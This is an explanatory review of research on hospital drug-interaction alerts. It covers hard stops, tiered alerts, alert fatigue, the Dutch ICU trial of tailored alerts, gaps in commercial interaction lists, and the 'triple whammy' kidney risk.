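The university's ethics board stopped the planned seven-month trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic cotrimoxazole, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three.

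The same board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects, and they found the delays through those checks.

Accounts conflict on whether the alert harmed patients. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", and HealthExec quotes him as saying it "later caused harm". The university's announcement, from Penn Medicine, says none of the four patients was harmed. The registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping.

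The published paper makes a weaker claim than the interviews. It reports that the alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment, but not that the delays injured them. The delays put these patients at serious risk, but Strom and Schinnar add that a review of the patients' records found no infection or clotting event that the delays could have caused.

The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned only 52 patients, so the four who had a delay were about one in 13. If the difference in response rates (57.2% against 13.5%) held for patients as well as for alerts, and if every desired response spared a patient the combination, the hard stop kept about 23 patients from receiving both drugs, or roughly six for each patient delayed.

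The trial cannot show whether avoiding six combinations justifies a delay in treatment. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's who wrote an editorial on the trial, argued that the patients who needed cotrimoxazole were in more danger without it than from the interaction, because it is the best single drug for some serious infections (International Business Times, *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*).

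### What happened when the hard stops disappeared

The outpatient clinics at Brigham and Women's used the tiers and hard stops, unlike the hospital's wards in the earlier study. The clinics lost both on 31 May 2015, when the hospital replaced its home-built records system with Epic, a commercial one. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) compared the six months before the change with the six months after.

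At that time, Epic could not be set up to give hard stops or silent notices for drug interactions. Every alert in all three tiers therefore interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss any of them, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. The new system also showed all the alerts together when the doctor came to sign the orders, whereas the old one had shown each alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug. The doctor could dismiss the whole batch with a single click, and the hospital decided not to require a reason. It also replaced its own short list of interactions with a much longer commercial one.

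Interruptions for drug interactions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% in the top tier and from 29.3% to 7.5% in the middle tier.

The longer list explains some of the drop in acceptance, since it presumably contained more warnings that clinicians were right to ignore. But acceptance also fell for drug pairs that appeared in both systems. Five of the old system's most common hard-stop pairs were also on the new list, most of them combining the cholesterol drug simvastatin with another medicine. Clinicians accepted 28 of the 173 alerts for these five pairs, or 16%. For warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a middle-tier pair that doctors could override in both systems, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

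The hospital suspected alert fatigue, so on 1 March 2016 it hid the bottom tier of alerts unless a doctor asked to see it. This halved the number of interaction alerts. If fatigue had caused most of the fall in acceptance, the acceptance rate for the remaining alerts should have recovered strongly, but it rose only a little.

| Setting | Top tier accepted | Middle tier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Untiered wards, 2004–05 | 34% | 10% |
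| Tiered wards, 2004–05 | 100% | 29% |
| Clinics with hard stops, to May 2015 | 100% | 29.3% |
| Clinics without hard stops, June to November 2015 | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Clinics, six months before hiding the bottom tier | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Clinics, six months after hiding it | 12.7% | 9.2% |

The middle tier had lost about 22 percentage points and regained 2.3. Fatigue may take longer than six months to wear off, or doctors may not regain trust in a system they have learned to ignore. Wright and colleagues raise the second possibility and say it needs further study.

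They believe that acceptance fell mainly because the tiers were no longer clearly different. Their main support is the earlier Boston study, which they describe as showing what happened when one system added tiers. But Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals at a single point in time, so the study is weaker evidence than that description suggests. The explanation also fits the middle tier better than the top one. In the middle tier, acceptance after the switch (7.5%) was close to that on the untiered wards a decade earlier (10%). In the top tier it was far lower (8.4% against 34%), although neither group of doctors faced a hard stop. Much of the remaining gap may be due to alerts appearing in batches at signing, which doctors could dismiss with a single click, or to the different drugs in the new top tier.

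Acceptance may also have been falling before 2015. In the same hospital network, clinicians accepted 46% of middle-tier alerts in Paterno's outpatient data from 2004–05, about 40% in Slight and colleagues' data from 2009–11, and 29.3% in the last months of the old system. The clinics and the list varied, so this is only weak evidence that acceptance of tiered alerts can decline over the years.

### Appropriateness and adverse events after the switch

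In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato, Wong and their colleagues (2020) reviewed how many of the hospital's overrides in wards and clinics were appropriate in the year from April 2016. They looked at drug pairs that had once been hard stops and others they considered high priority.

Clinicians overrode 193 (87.3%) of the alerts for former hard stops. Using criteria set in advance, reviewers judged only one of those overrides (0.5%) appropriate. This low rate partly reflects the experts' earlier decision that nobody should combine these drugs, since reviewers who share that view will find very few good reasons to combine them.

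For the other high-priority pairs, clinicians overrode 95.8% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 68.7% of a sample of 371 overrides appropriate. The paper's combined figure of 45.4% applies only to the reviewed overrides, a third of which involved former hard stops. Former hard stops account for only about 1% of the 15,318 overrides that took place. If the sample is representative, weighting the two groups by their true numbers gives about 68%, almost the same share that Slight and colleagues found among heavy overriders before the switch.

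In a quarter of the reviewed overrides, the patient never received the medication. Of the 423 overrides where the patient did, 29 (6.9%) were followed by an adverse drug event. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones (P = 0.038). The researchers did not measure the rate under the old system, so these figures do not show how many events the hard stops had been preventing. Wong and colleagues' intensive care results, as summarised by Poly and colleagues, point in the same direction but show a wider gap between inappropriate and appropriate overrides.

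An earlier, smaller study of the hospital's intensive care units, *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017), compared three months under each system. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%. In the commercial system, doctors overrode 73 alerts labelled "contraindicated", meaning that nobody should give the two drugs together. Patients received both drugs in 43 of these cases, and a pharmacist who read their records found no resulting adverse event.

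This result is only partly reassuring, because with no events in 43 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, roughly what Edrees and colleagues found. Only 12 of the 73 alerts had been hard stops in the old system. The commercial list applied its strongest label far more freely than the hospital's committee had, and its top tier would have been a poor basis for automatic blocking.

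### Switching off a whole tier

Hiding the least severe alerts did little at Brigham and Women's. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, already suppressed alerts for mild drug interactions, and on 22 January 2014 it turned off alerts for intermediate ones too, leaving only those for severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, each with more than 240,000 medication orders.

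The share of orders that triggered a medication alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see how doctors responded to each type of alert, the researchers looked at orders that produced exactly one:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
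| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but removing poorly accepted alerts could explain the entire increase. The records from before the change did not separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If doctors accepted 3.9% of severe alerts both before and after the change, and the number of severe alerts stayed about the same, they would have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate ones. The researchers concede that they might have found no difference if they could have compared severe alerts alone.

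The other rows are evidence against a general recovery of attention. Acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. If doctors had been ignoring good warnings because there were so many bad ones, they should have accepted more of both kinds once there were fewer bad ones.

The change still spared doctors many interruptions, almost all of which they had been dismissing. But doctors also accepted roughly 220 fewer interaction alerts over five months. Nobody checked whether those alerts had prevented harm, and the researchers did not measure patient outcomes. Even after the change, doctors rejected 96% of the severe alerts. The hospital still showed these at signing, in the same font and colour as other types of alert, so an alert for a severe interaction looked the same as one for a duplicate order.

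### How many alerts can be hard stops

None of these studies compared different numbers of hard stops, so they do not establish a maximum. Hospitals in Boston used hard stops the longest, for over a decade, and hard stops made up 0.4% of their outpatient interaction alerts. A review of research on hard stops, reported by TechTarget, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they rarely encountered them.

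However, even a short list of hard stops can cause trouble. The Philadelphia hospitals blocked only one pair of drugs, warfarin and cotrimoxazole, but that pair stopped clinicians about eight times as often as Boston's entire list of hard stops, after adjusting for the number of clinicians and the length of each study. Hospital inpatients take more drugs than clinic patients, which may explain some of the difference. The more important problem was that some patients needed both drugs.

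The committee in Boston had put the same pair in the middle tier. Clinicians at the 31 practices in Paterno's thesis received 260 alerts about the pair in a year and accepted 110, or 42%. That is not far below the Philadelphia block's 57%, although the settings and measures differ too much for a strict comparison. The Boston alert also let doctors who needed to prescribe both drugs continue immediately.

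Hospitals deciding whether to impose a hard stop must therefore consider how dangerous the combination is, how often someone has a good reason to use it, and how much a delay would hurt them. Strom called the dangerous combination of warfarin and cotrimoxazole one of the "very, very few" interactions that researchers have shown to matter. He still concluded that hospitals should reserve hard stops for cases with no legitimate exception, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Few combinations are likely to meet that standard, and a commercial list's "contraindicated" label is not enough to identify them.

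### What an exception route must do

A hospital that blocks a combination with legitimate uses has to provide a way round the block. With the Philadelphia alert, prescribers had to telephone the pharmacy, and Strom thought the delays probably occurred because they were distracted partway through and never called. The software had stopped the order, and no one else knew a patient was waiting for it. An exception route should let the doctor finish the request without leaving the screen, or pass the unfinished request to someone who will follow it up.

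Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has used a route of the first kind. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how a doctor there can override an alert by entering a password. This takes deliberate effort but does not depend on anyone answering a telephone.

The route must also cover the situations that doctors will meet. The message in Philadelphia covered an urgent need for the antibiotic, but it told doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first and gave no option for patients who needed both. Two of the four delays were of warfarin. The message also didn't mention the on-screen exception for preventing pneumonia, which may be one reason doctors used the exception so little.

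If an exception is easy to obtain, however, the justification can become a formality. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons that record systems at 10 sites offered doctors for overriding an interaction alert. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. With many, the doctor promised a later action, such as a lower dose or a blood test, but then had to remember to order it separately. With others, the doctor left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the reason and so would not know about it.

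Slight and colleagues had already found that clinicians kept only about a third of their promises to monitor the patient. To address this, Wright and colleagues suggest making the alert actionable, so that a doctor who chooses "will monitor" orders the blood test in the same step.

Someone also has to check how the block affects patients. The log in Philadelphia recorded a delayed treatment as a desired response if the doctor did not reorder within 10 minutes, so the four patients whose treatment was delayed would have counted as successes. The researchers found them only because the ethics board had insisted on monthly checks. Afterwards the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist telephone the prescriber. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, and some, such as patients with HIV, had good reason to.

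## The Dutch trial of alerts limited to high-risk combinations

Much of the evidence on trimming alerts in American hospitals comes from comparing different hospitals or different years. In a randomised trial in 2018 and 2019, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that specialists considered high-risk in intensive care. The trial measured how often patients still received those combinations. After adjustment, the rate was 12% lower with the limited alerts.

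A general-purpose list of drug interactions suits intensive care badly. Patients there take many drugs, and their kidneys and livers often work poorly, so an interaction can hurt them more. But staff watch them continuously and can catch many effects early. The trial units' software used the G-standard, a national Dutch list that originated in outpatient care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues argue in the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (2019), that this mismatch causes alert fatigue.

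### How the experts chose

To build the shorter list, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2020), in *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions*, first searched seven years of drug records from six Dutch units. They found 216 types of interaction and set aside 68 that were both rare and less severe. The other 148 went to a panel made up almost entirely of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists. Of the 30 experts invited, 27 answered the first questionnaire and 26 the second. They scored each interaction from 1 to 5:

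| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The adverse effects are negligible |
| 2 | Routine monitoring will limit the harm |
| 3 | Extra monitoring, or a change of dose or timing, can limit the harm |
| 4 | The harm can be substantial but is acceptable and treatable |
| 5 | Doctors should preferably avoid the combination |

An interaction stayed on the list if its most common score was 3 or higher, unless more than 10% of experts chose 1 or 2 and more than 10% chose 5. Some of the experts met to discuss those split cases for about five minutes each and scored them again, which left nine unresolved.

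| Type of interaction | Assessed | Agreed on | Kept, as a share of those agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at least 100 times | 73 | 68 | 25 (37%) |
| Rarer, but with severe consequences on record | 75 | 71 | 61 (86%) |
| Total | 148 | 139 | 86 (62%) |

A score of 2 means that an interaction matters but staff are already looking for the harm. The panel therefore dropped all eight interactions that disturb electrolytes such as potassium, which intensive care units measure routinely. It also kept only 2 of the 16 for which the standard advice is to check how quickly the blood clots, but it kept all 37 that call for measuring the level of a drug in the blood. Dropping the electrolyte and clotting alerts would have been much riskier in the Harvard-affiliated practices, where clinicians often didn't do the monitoring they had promised.

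The shorter list removes more alerts than one would expect from the 62%, because the panel mostly dropped common interactions. Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, applied the list to 103,871 past admissions at 13 units. The average rate of potential interactions fell from 70.1 per 1,000 drug administrations to 31.0 when they counted only the relevant ones. The 62% is a share of interaction types, although NEJM Clinician describes it as a share of alerts. Relevant interactions made up only 47% of those that occurred.

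The panel's judgement could still be wrong. The researchers suggest that experts rated rare interactions as relevant more often because they were less familiar with the drugs. Experts may also have discounted common interactions because they see them every day and rarely notice harm. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, a German panel of senior pharmacists rated 65 of 88 interactions (74%) as relevant. This higher share is unsurprising because the candidates came from a database of cases in which pharmacists had already intervened.

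### How the units switched

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually receives the new system, but at different times. An independent researcher randomised the order. Under the protocol, all nine units began with their existing arrangements, one switched each month, and all had the new alerts by the tenth month. Patients treated before their unit switched formed the control group.

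Bakker and colleagues preferred this design to an ordinary trial because some of the units already had interaction alerts, and they thought it unethical to take them away. The design also allows each unit's earlier results to be used in the analysis. Its main weakness is that patients with the new alerts tend to come from later months, so anything else that improved prescribing during the trial can look like an effect of the alerts. The researchers planned in their protocol to correct for such trends only if necessary, because they considered ten months fairly short.

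Doctors and researchers knew when each unit switched. Each unit could make small changes to its list during the first month, such as adding an alert its staff thought was missing.

### The result

The analysis included 9,887 patients. The 4,353 in the control group received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, and the 5,534 in the intervention group received 26.2. The unadjusted reduction was therefore 26%, but the adjusted reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

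The gap between the two figures probably comes partly from the design. A unit that switches early contributes mostly intervention patients, and one that switches late contributes mostly control patients. If the early units already gave fewer high-risk combinations, the raw averages credit the alerts with a difference that was there from the start. Randomising the order of nine units doesn't reliably prevent this. In the invented example below, the alerts reduce the rate by exactly 12% in each of two units:

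| | Patients before the switch | Rate before | Patients after the switch | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, switches early | 400 | 20.0 | 600 | 17.6 |
| Unit B, switches late | 600 | 40.0 | 400 | 35.2 |
| Both units together | 1,000 | 32.0 | 1,000 | 24.6 |

The combined rate falls by 23%, nearly twice the trial's estimate of 12%. The 12% is the better estimate because the trial's analysis adjusted for the grouping of patients within units and for patient characteristics that affect the outcome.

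The 12% reduction amounts to about four fewer combinations per 1,000 administrations. Patients in the earlier study of 13 units had about one relevant combination per admission, so a similar reduction there would mean one fewer for roughly every eight patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction, which a senior intensive care doctor on the team considered clinically relevant, but the confidence interval rules out an effect that large.

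### Monitoring and length of stay

Some critically ill patients need both drugs despite the risk, so the researchers also planned to measure whether doctors handled these combinations appropriately. The protocol counted a combination as appropriately handled if the records showed a recommended precaution, such as a blood test, a heart tracing or a change of dose. In the German-language review *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken*, Bellmann and Weiler (2024) report that doctors appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations after the switch and that patients spent less time in intensive care. They give no figures for either result.

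The improvement in monitoring is plausible, since an alert can prompt a test even when the doctor keeps both drugs. The shorter stay is harder to attribute to the alerts. *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug-drug interactions* (2023) covers 32,820 intensive care patients in the Netherlands who received combinations that can cause bleeding, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. Computer rules found signs of harm in the records of 1,141 patients. Experts reviewed 237 of these cases and confirmed that the interaction had harmed the patient in 155, or 65%. They judged about three-quarters of the injuries preventable, and about a fifth had prolonged the patient's stay in intensive care.

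If the reviewed patients were typical of those flagged, about 2.3% of the exposed patients had an injury that the rules could detect, and about 0.4% stayed longer because of one. Preventing 12% of those longer stays would barely change the average stay. The rules will have missed some injuries, but they would have to miss a great many for preventing injuries to explain a noticeable drop. Other changes during the trial, or differences between units, seem more likely explanations.

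The main outcome was also the number of combinations given, not the number of injuries. With fewer than 10,000 patients, the trial was probably too small to detect a 12% reduction in injuries. The trials that Holbrook and colleagues pooled may have had the same problem.

### Whether fewer alerts explain the result

Five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the intervention, which switched off the ones the panel considered irrelevant. The other four had no interaction alerts in their prescribing software, so their doctors saw more alerts afterward. The trial therefore doesn't prove that showing doctors fewer alerts makes them safer prescribers.

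The 12% is an average over the four units that gained alerts and the other five. If all nine counted equally, a 27% reduction in the four and no change in the five would produce the same average. The protocol listed earlier use of the software as a possible adjustment in the analysis. This adjustment would account for different starting points, but it would not show whether the effect differed between the two kinds of unit.

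Some evidence suggests that the choice of alerts mattered even where alerts were new. Seven of the 13 units in the 2021 study introduced alerts from the general list during the study period, and Bakker and colleagues saw no qualitative change afterwards in either relevant or other interactions. If the untailored list had no effect in those units, the short list may have succeeded in the trial because it was short. However, the before-and-after comparison was informal, and the researchers did not design the study to test it.

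As part of the intervention, a researcher also trained the doctors in every unit on the new alerts, and before the switch each unit received two reports comparing its interactions with those of the other units. The training or the reports alone could have changed prescribing.

A more direct test of alert fatigue would check whether doctors in the five units that already had alerts dismissed fewer relevant alerts after the irrelevant ones were removed. At Johns Hopkins Bayview and Brigham and Women's, removing low-level alerts did little or nothing to reduce dismissals of relevant ones. The trial supports giving intensive care doctors a short, well-chosen list of alerts, but we can't tell from the 12% alone how much of the benefit came from removing alerts.

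### Alerts that use the patient's own data

The Dutch panel chose a single list of drug interactions that should trigger alerts for all intensive care patients. Software can be more selective by checking each patient's blood tests, age or other drugs before interrupting the doctor.

*Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) presents decision trees for eight drug interactions whose alerts doctors at an Arizona hospital often overrode. One tree covers citalopram, an antidepressant that can disturb the heart rhythm when combined with certain other drugs. It uses the dose and risk factors such as age, low potassium and an abnormal heart tracing. After running the trees on three months of old records, the researchers estimated that the trees could remove more than half of the interrupting alerts. No doctor saw these alerts, so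 the test does not show whether the trees would change prescribing or how many injuries they would miss.

In a study cited by Chou and colleagues, Muylle and colleagues tested a simple rule in a working hospital for alerts about drug combinations that raise potassium in the blood, which can stop the heart. The software interrupted doctors about these combinations only if a recent test showed potassium of at least 5 millimoles per litre. Interrupting alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in the rate of high potassium.

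Doctors accepted 24.4% of 1,461 alerts before the change and 87.6% of 89 afterwards, so the number of accepted alerts fell from about 356 to 78. The rule removed many alerts that doctors would have acted on, along with the ones they ignored. The potassium results suggest that most of those actions were unnecessary, though a study can easily miss a small increase in a rare harm. A rule of this kind also warns late, because the patient's potassium must already be high.

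People find the cases that such software misses only by searching for them. *Prevalence and risk factors of potentially inappropriate medications at discharge*, a 2026 study of older patients with heart failure, identified 14 patients whose doctors had not adjusted a drug for poor kidney function. The records system gave no alert for any of them. Nine had severely reduced kidney function but were taking a standard dose of spironolactone with a blood pressure drug, and both drugs raise potassium. All nine already had potassium above 4.5, but only two had a documented check in the week after leaving hospital. An alert rule with a potassium threshold of 5 would also have missed any of the nine whose level was between 4.5 and 5.

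Using patient data doesn't guarantee few alerts either. In *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients* (2024), rules based partly on test results produced 8,073 high-priority alerts for 3,754 patients, or about two each. Potassium levels were the most common trigger. Pharmacists handled 7,907 alerts on the first day, and the count on day seven was 5,261. The drop might reflect the pharmacists' work, patients' natural recovery or patients going home, so it can't by itself show how many alerts needed a response.

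Some errors come from the rules themselves. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts and judged 17.3% of them inappropriate in content. In 28 cases, the software warned about high potassium because the patient was taking a product, such as a laxative, that contained only a very small amount of potassium.

Researchers have also tried training models on past decisions instead of writing rules by hand. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, includes models that predict how a doctor will respond to an alert, so that software can hide alerts the doctor would probably dismiss. But a model trained on inappropriate overrides, like those Slight and colleagues found, would tend to hide the same warnings from the next doctor.

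## What lists of dangerous combinations leave out

An alert can warn only about combinations on the hospital's interaction list, or knowledge base. The Dutch panel considered each interaction before dropping it from its list. Other gaps are less deliberate, and arise because suppliers disagree about what belongs on a list, hospitals switch off much of the list they buy, and nearly all lists consist of pairs.

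### How suppliers build a list, and why they disagree

Most American hospitals buy their list of drug interactions from a commercial supplier, whose editors look for them in drug labels, case reports and clinical studies and then grade each one. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) describes DelphiCare, a commercial list used in Belgium. It has six levels of severity, from "contraindicated" to "no action needed". A separate scale records whether an interaction is documented in published reports, only expected by the editors, unknown, or unlikely.

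Governments and expert panels write lists too. South Korea's national list, taken from product labels, had 476 drug pairs at the time of the study. An American panel chose 15 high-priority interactions that every record system should warn about, and another 33 low-priority ones for which warnings should not interrupt a doctor.

The evidence behind an entry is often weak, since it would be unethical to run a trial to measure the harm from a suspected combination. Cornu and colleagues note that much of the evidence is theoretical or comes from case reports. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compares how three databases grade the same 107 interactions, and only eight have evidence rated as excellent in one of them, Micromedex. Editors must therefore use their own judgment, and they differ on whether a plausible mechanism or a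 single case justifies a warning.

Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, applied three commercial lists to the same prescriptions:

| List | Drug pairs | Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First DataBank | 1.6 million | 25 |
| Multum | 4.8 million | 84 |
| Micromedex | 4.5 million | 145 |

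Together the lists contained 8.6 million different pairs. Only 5% were in all three lists, and 79% were in just one. Even the largest list lacked about 44% of the pairs. These counts are inflated because they treat different strengths and forms of a drug as separate items, but other comparisons give similar results. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) found that 78% of 121,351 pairs appeared in only one source. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) found the same for 63.8% of 2,496 interactions involving six anticoagulants in Switzerland.

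Commercial suppliers agree much more on the most dangerous pairs. All three commercial lists in the study by Fung and colleagues covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that a US government list of highly significant interactions would have produced. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) found that these two public sources covered only about 60% of 360 critical interactions.

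A hospital could merge several lists to fill the gaps in each, but the alerts would interrupt staff more often. Micromedex would have raised nearly six times as many alerts as First DataBank, and a merged list that included Micromedex would raise at least as many as Micromedex does.

Severity labels vary as well. Of the 107 interactions in the anticoagulant study, Micromedex rated 61% as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. A hospital that showed only major alerts would get almost four times as many from Micromedex as from Lexicomp. The practical advice differed less. Micromedex recommended avoiding or replacing a drug in 23% of cases, Drugs.com in 13% and Lexicomp in 15%. Fung and colleagues also found more agreement than disagreement about severity, especially for contraindicated pairs.

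### Fifteen interactions in five record systems

Cornu and colleagues checked five hospital record systems in four countries against the American panel's 15 high-priority interactions, using data from 2009 to 2012. Each interaction involves two drug classes, such as triptans for migraine and monoamine oxidase inhibitors for depression. Together, the 15 interactions include 742 specific drug pairs.

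| System | Interactions with an active alert (of 15) | Specific pairs in the database (of 742) | Specific pairs with an active alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, inpatients | 15 | 462 | 462 |
| Boston, outpatients | 15 | 441 | 441 |
| Birmingham, UK | 11 | 212 | 111 |
| Seoul | 11 | 53 | 53 |
| Brussels | 9 | 619 | 52 |

The Brussels hospital had the fullest database and the fewest active alerts. It had switched on alerts for 8.4% of the relevant pairs in its database, while Birmingham had switched on 52.4%. Brussels showed an alert only if the interaction was in the top two severity levels and published reports documented it. Its doctors received 215 alerts about the relevant pairs from 2009 to 2011, whereas the full database would have produced 3,648. Doctors also overrode between 57% and 83% of the active alerts they could dismiss, depending on the system.

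Not every inactive pair was a dangerous omission, because the panel judged whole classes and the risk varies within a class. One high-priority interaction is between drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. Within it, DelphiCare's highest severity level applied to the heart drug quinidine with methadone, but its second lowest applied to quinidine with the malaria drug chloroquine.

Counting interactions can also make coverage look better than it is. The cancer drug irinotecan interacts with 23 drugs that strongly inhibit CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines. Both Boston systems included only one of the 23, ketoconazole, and the Seoul system included only atazanavir, but all three still count as covering the interaction.

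Birmingham's four missing interactions each involved a drug that doctors could not order through its software. One drug had no UK licence, and the hospital did not recommend two others. Doctors there still prescribed the fourth, irinotecan, largely on paper, so the software could not check it. Seoul's gaps are harder to excuse. Its list omitted the combination of rifampin, an antibiotic, and atazanavir, an HIV drug. Combinations of this type can damage the liver and leave too little of the HIV drug in the blood.

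Boston's perfect score is not an independent result, because researchers from the same hospital group helped to write the list of 15.

### Simulated orders in US hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, runs an annual test of the alerts that hospitals have switched on. Staff enter dangerous orders for 10 to 14 fictitious patients and record which ones trigger a warning. The hospital's score is the percentage of these orders that trigger one.

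*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medi-Span, a commercial list, scored 94% on the test with every alert switched on. The hospitals that used Medi-Span, 358 in all, averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. The full product caught every test order involving a drug interaction. Hospitals caught an average of 78.0% of these orders in 2018 and 72.3% in 2019, so their coverage of interactions fell while their overall scores rose.

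The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, which points to local settings as the main cause. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and this conclusion suits a supplier, but newer results support it. In the 2024 test, scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16, even though all the hospitals within each group used the same record system and the same list.

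However, 94% is not a sensible target for a working hospital. The score counted only the dangerous orders that the software caught and deducted nothing for needless warnings, and doctors would struggle to work with every alert switched on.

Nationally, 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for electronic prescribing in 2025, up from 66% in 2018, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). But a hospital can meet the standard even if its software fails to warn about 40% of serious errors, according to the group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025). The test also includes wrong doses and drugs that don't suit the patient's age or illness, so a hospital could pass even if its software covers drug interactions poorly.

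### When each pair looks acceptable

A table of pairs can miss a three-drug hazard like the "triple whammy" from the first section. The kidney filters blood under pressure, and each of the three drugs can lower that pressure in a different way. A diuretic reduces blood volume. An anti-inflammatory painkiller narrows the vessels that lead into the filter. The third drug, either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, lowers blood pressure and widens the vessels that lead out. When a patient takes all three, the kidney can do little to compensate.

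The American panel's low-priority list contains every pair in this trio, at least when the blood pressure drug is an ACE inhibitor and the diuretic is a thiazide, a common type. None of the five systems in Cornu and colleagues' study had an active alert for any of those pairs. Leapfrog advises against warnings for two of them: captopril (an ACE inhibitor) with a thiazide, and anti-inflammatory painkillers with a thiazide. If a hospital follows this advice and its software checks only pairs, a doctor who prescribes all three drugs will get no warning.

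The advice is reasonable for each pair alone. In Brussels, alerts for the three pairs would have appeared about 8,600 times in three years, mostly for patients in little danger.

Most studies find that the trio is riskier than its parts. Maese, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan*, cite a meta-analysis of over two million people in which patients on all three drugs had about twice the risk of acute kidney injury. They also cite a study that found 8.82 cases a year per 1,000 people on the trio, against 3.40 per 1,000 among everyone taking any of the drugs. McGill University's *Absolute risk still low, but doctors and patients should be vigilant* (2013) reports that in a British study of 487,372 patients, the risk was higher with all three drugs, especially at the start of treatment, but still low in absolute terms.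 An editorial published with that study said the jury was "still out" on whether the pairs were safe, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

Some of the apparent risk may come from differences between patients. The Japanese claims study in the first section, *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, found that adding the painkiller doubled the rate of kidney injury. But when it compared 2,909 patients who had a kidney injury with themselves at other times, the odds ratio for the painkiller was only 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.78).

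Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, question whether the danger requires all three drugs. They followed 92,880 Japanese patients who had at least one kidney injury and compared each patient's periods on and off the drugs. The rate of injury on all three was almost the same as on a diuretic and a painkiller alone (rate ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19), so the blood pressure drug seemed to add no risk.

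If that is right, the hazard is a pair after all, and an ordinary list could include it, but the list would need to distinguish between types of diuretic. Among patients already on the other two drugs, a loop diuretic, the most powerful type, was associated with 13.6 times the rate of kidney injury, and a thiazide with only 1.38 times. The panel may have been right to give thiazides low priority, but loop diuretics could still deserve an alert.

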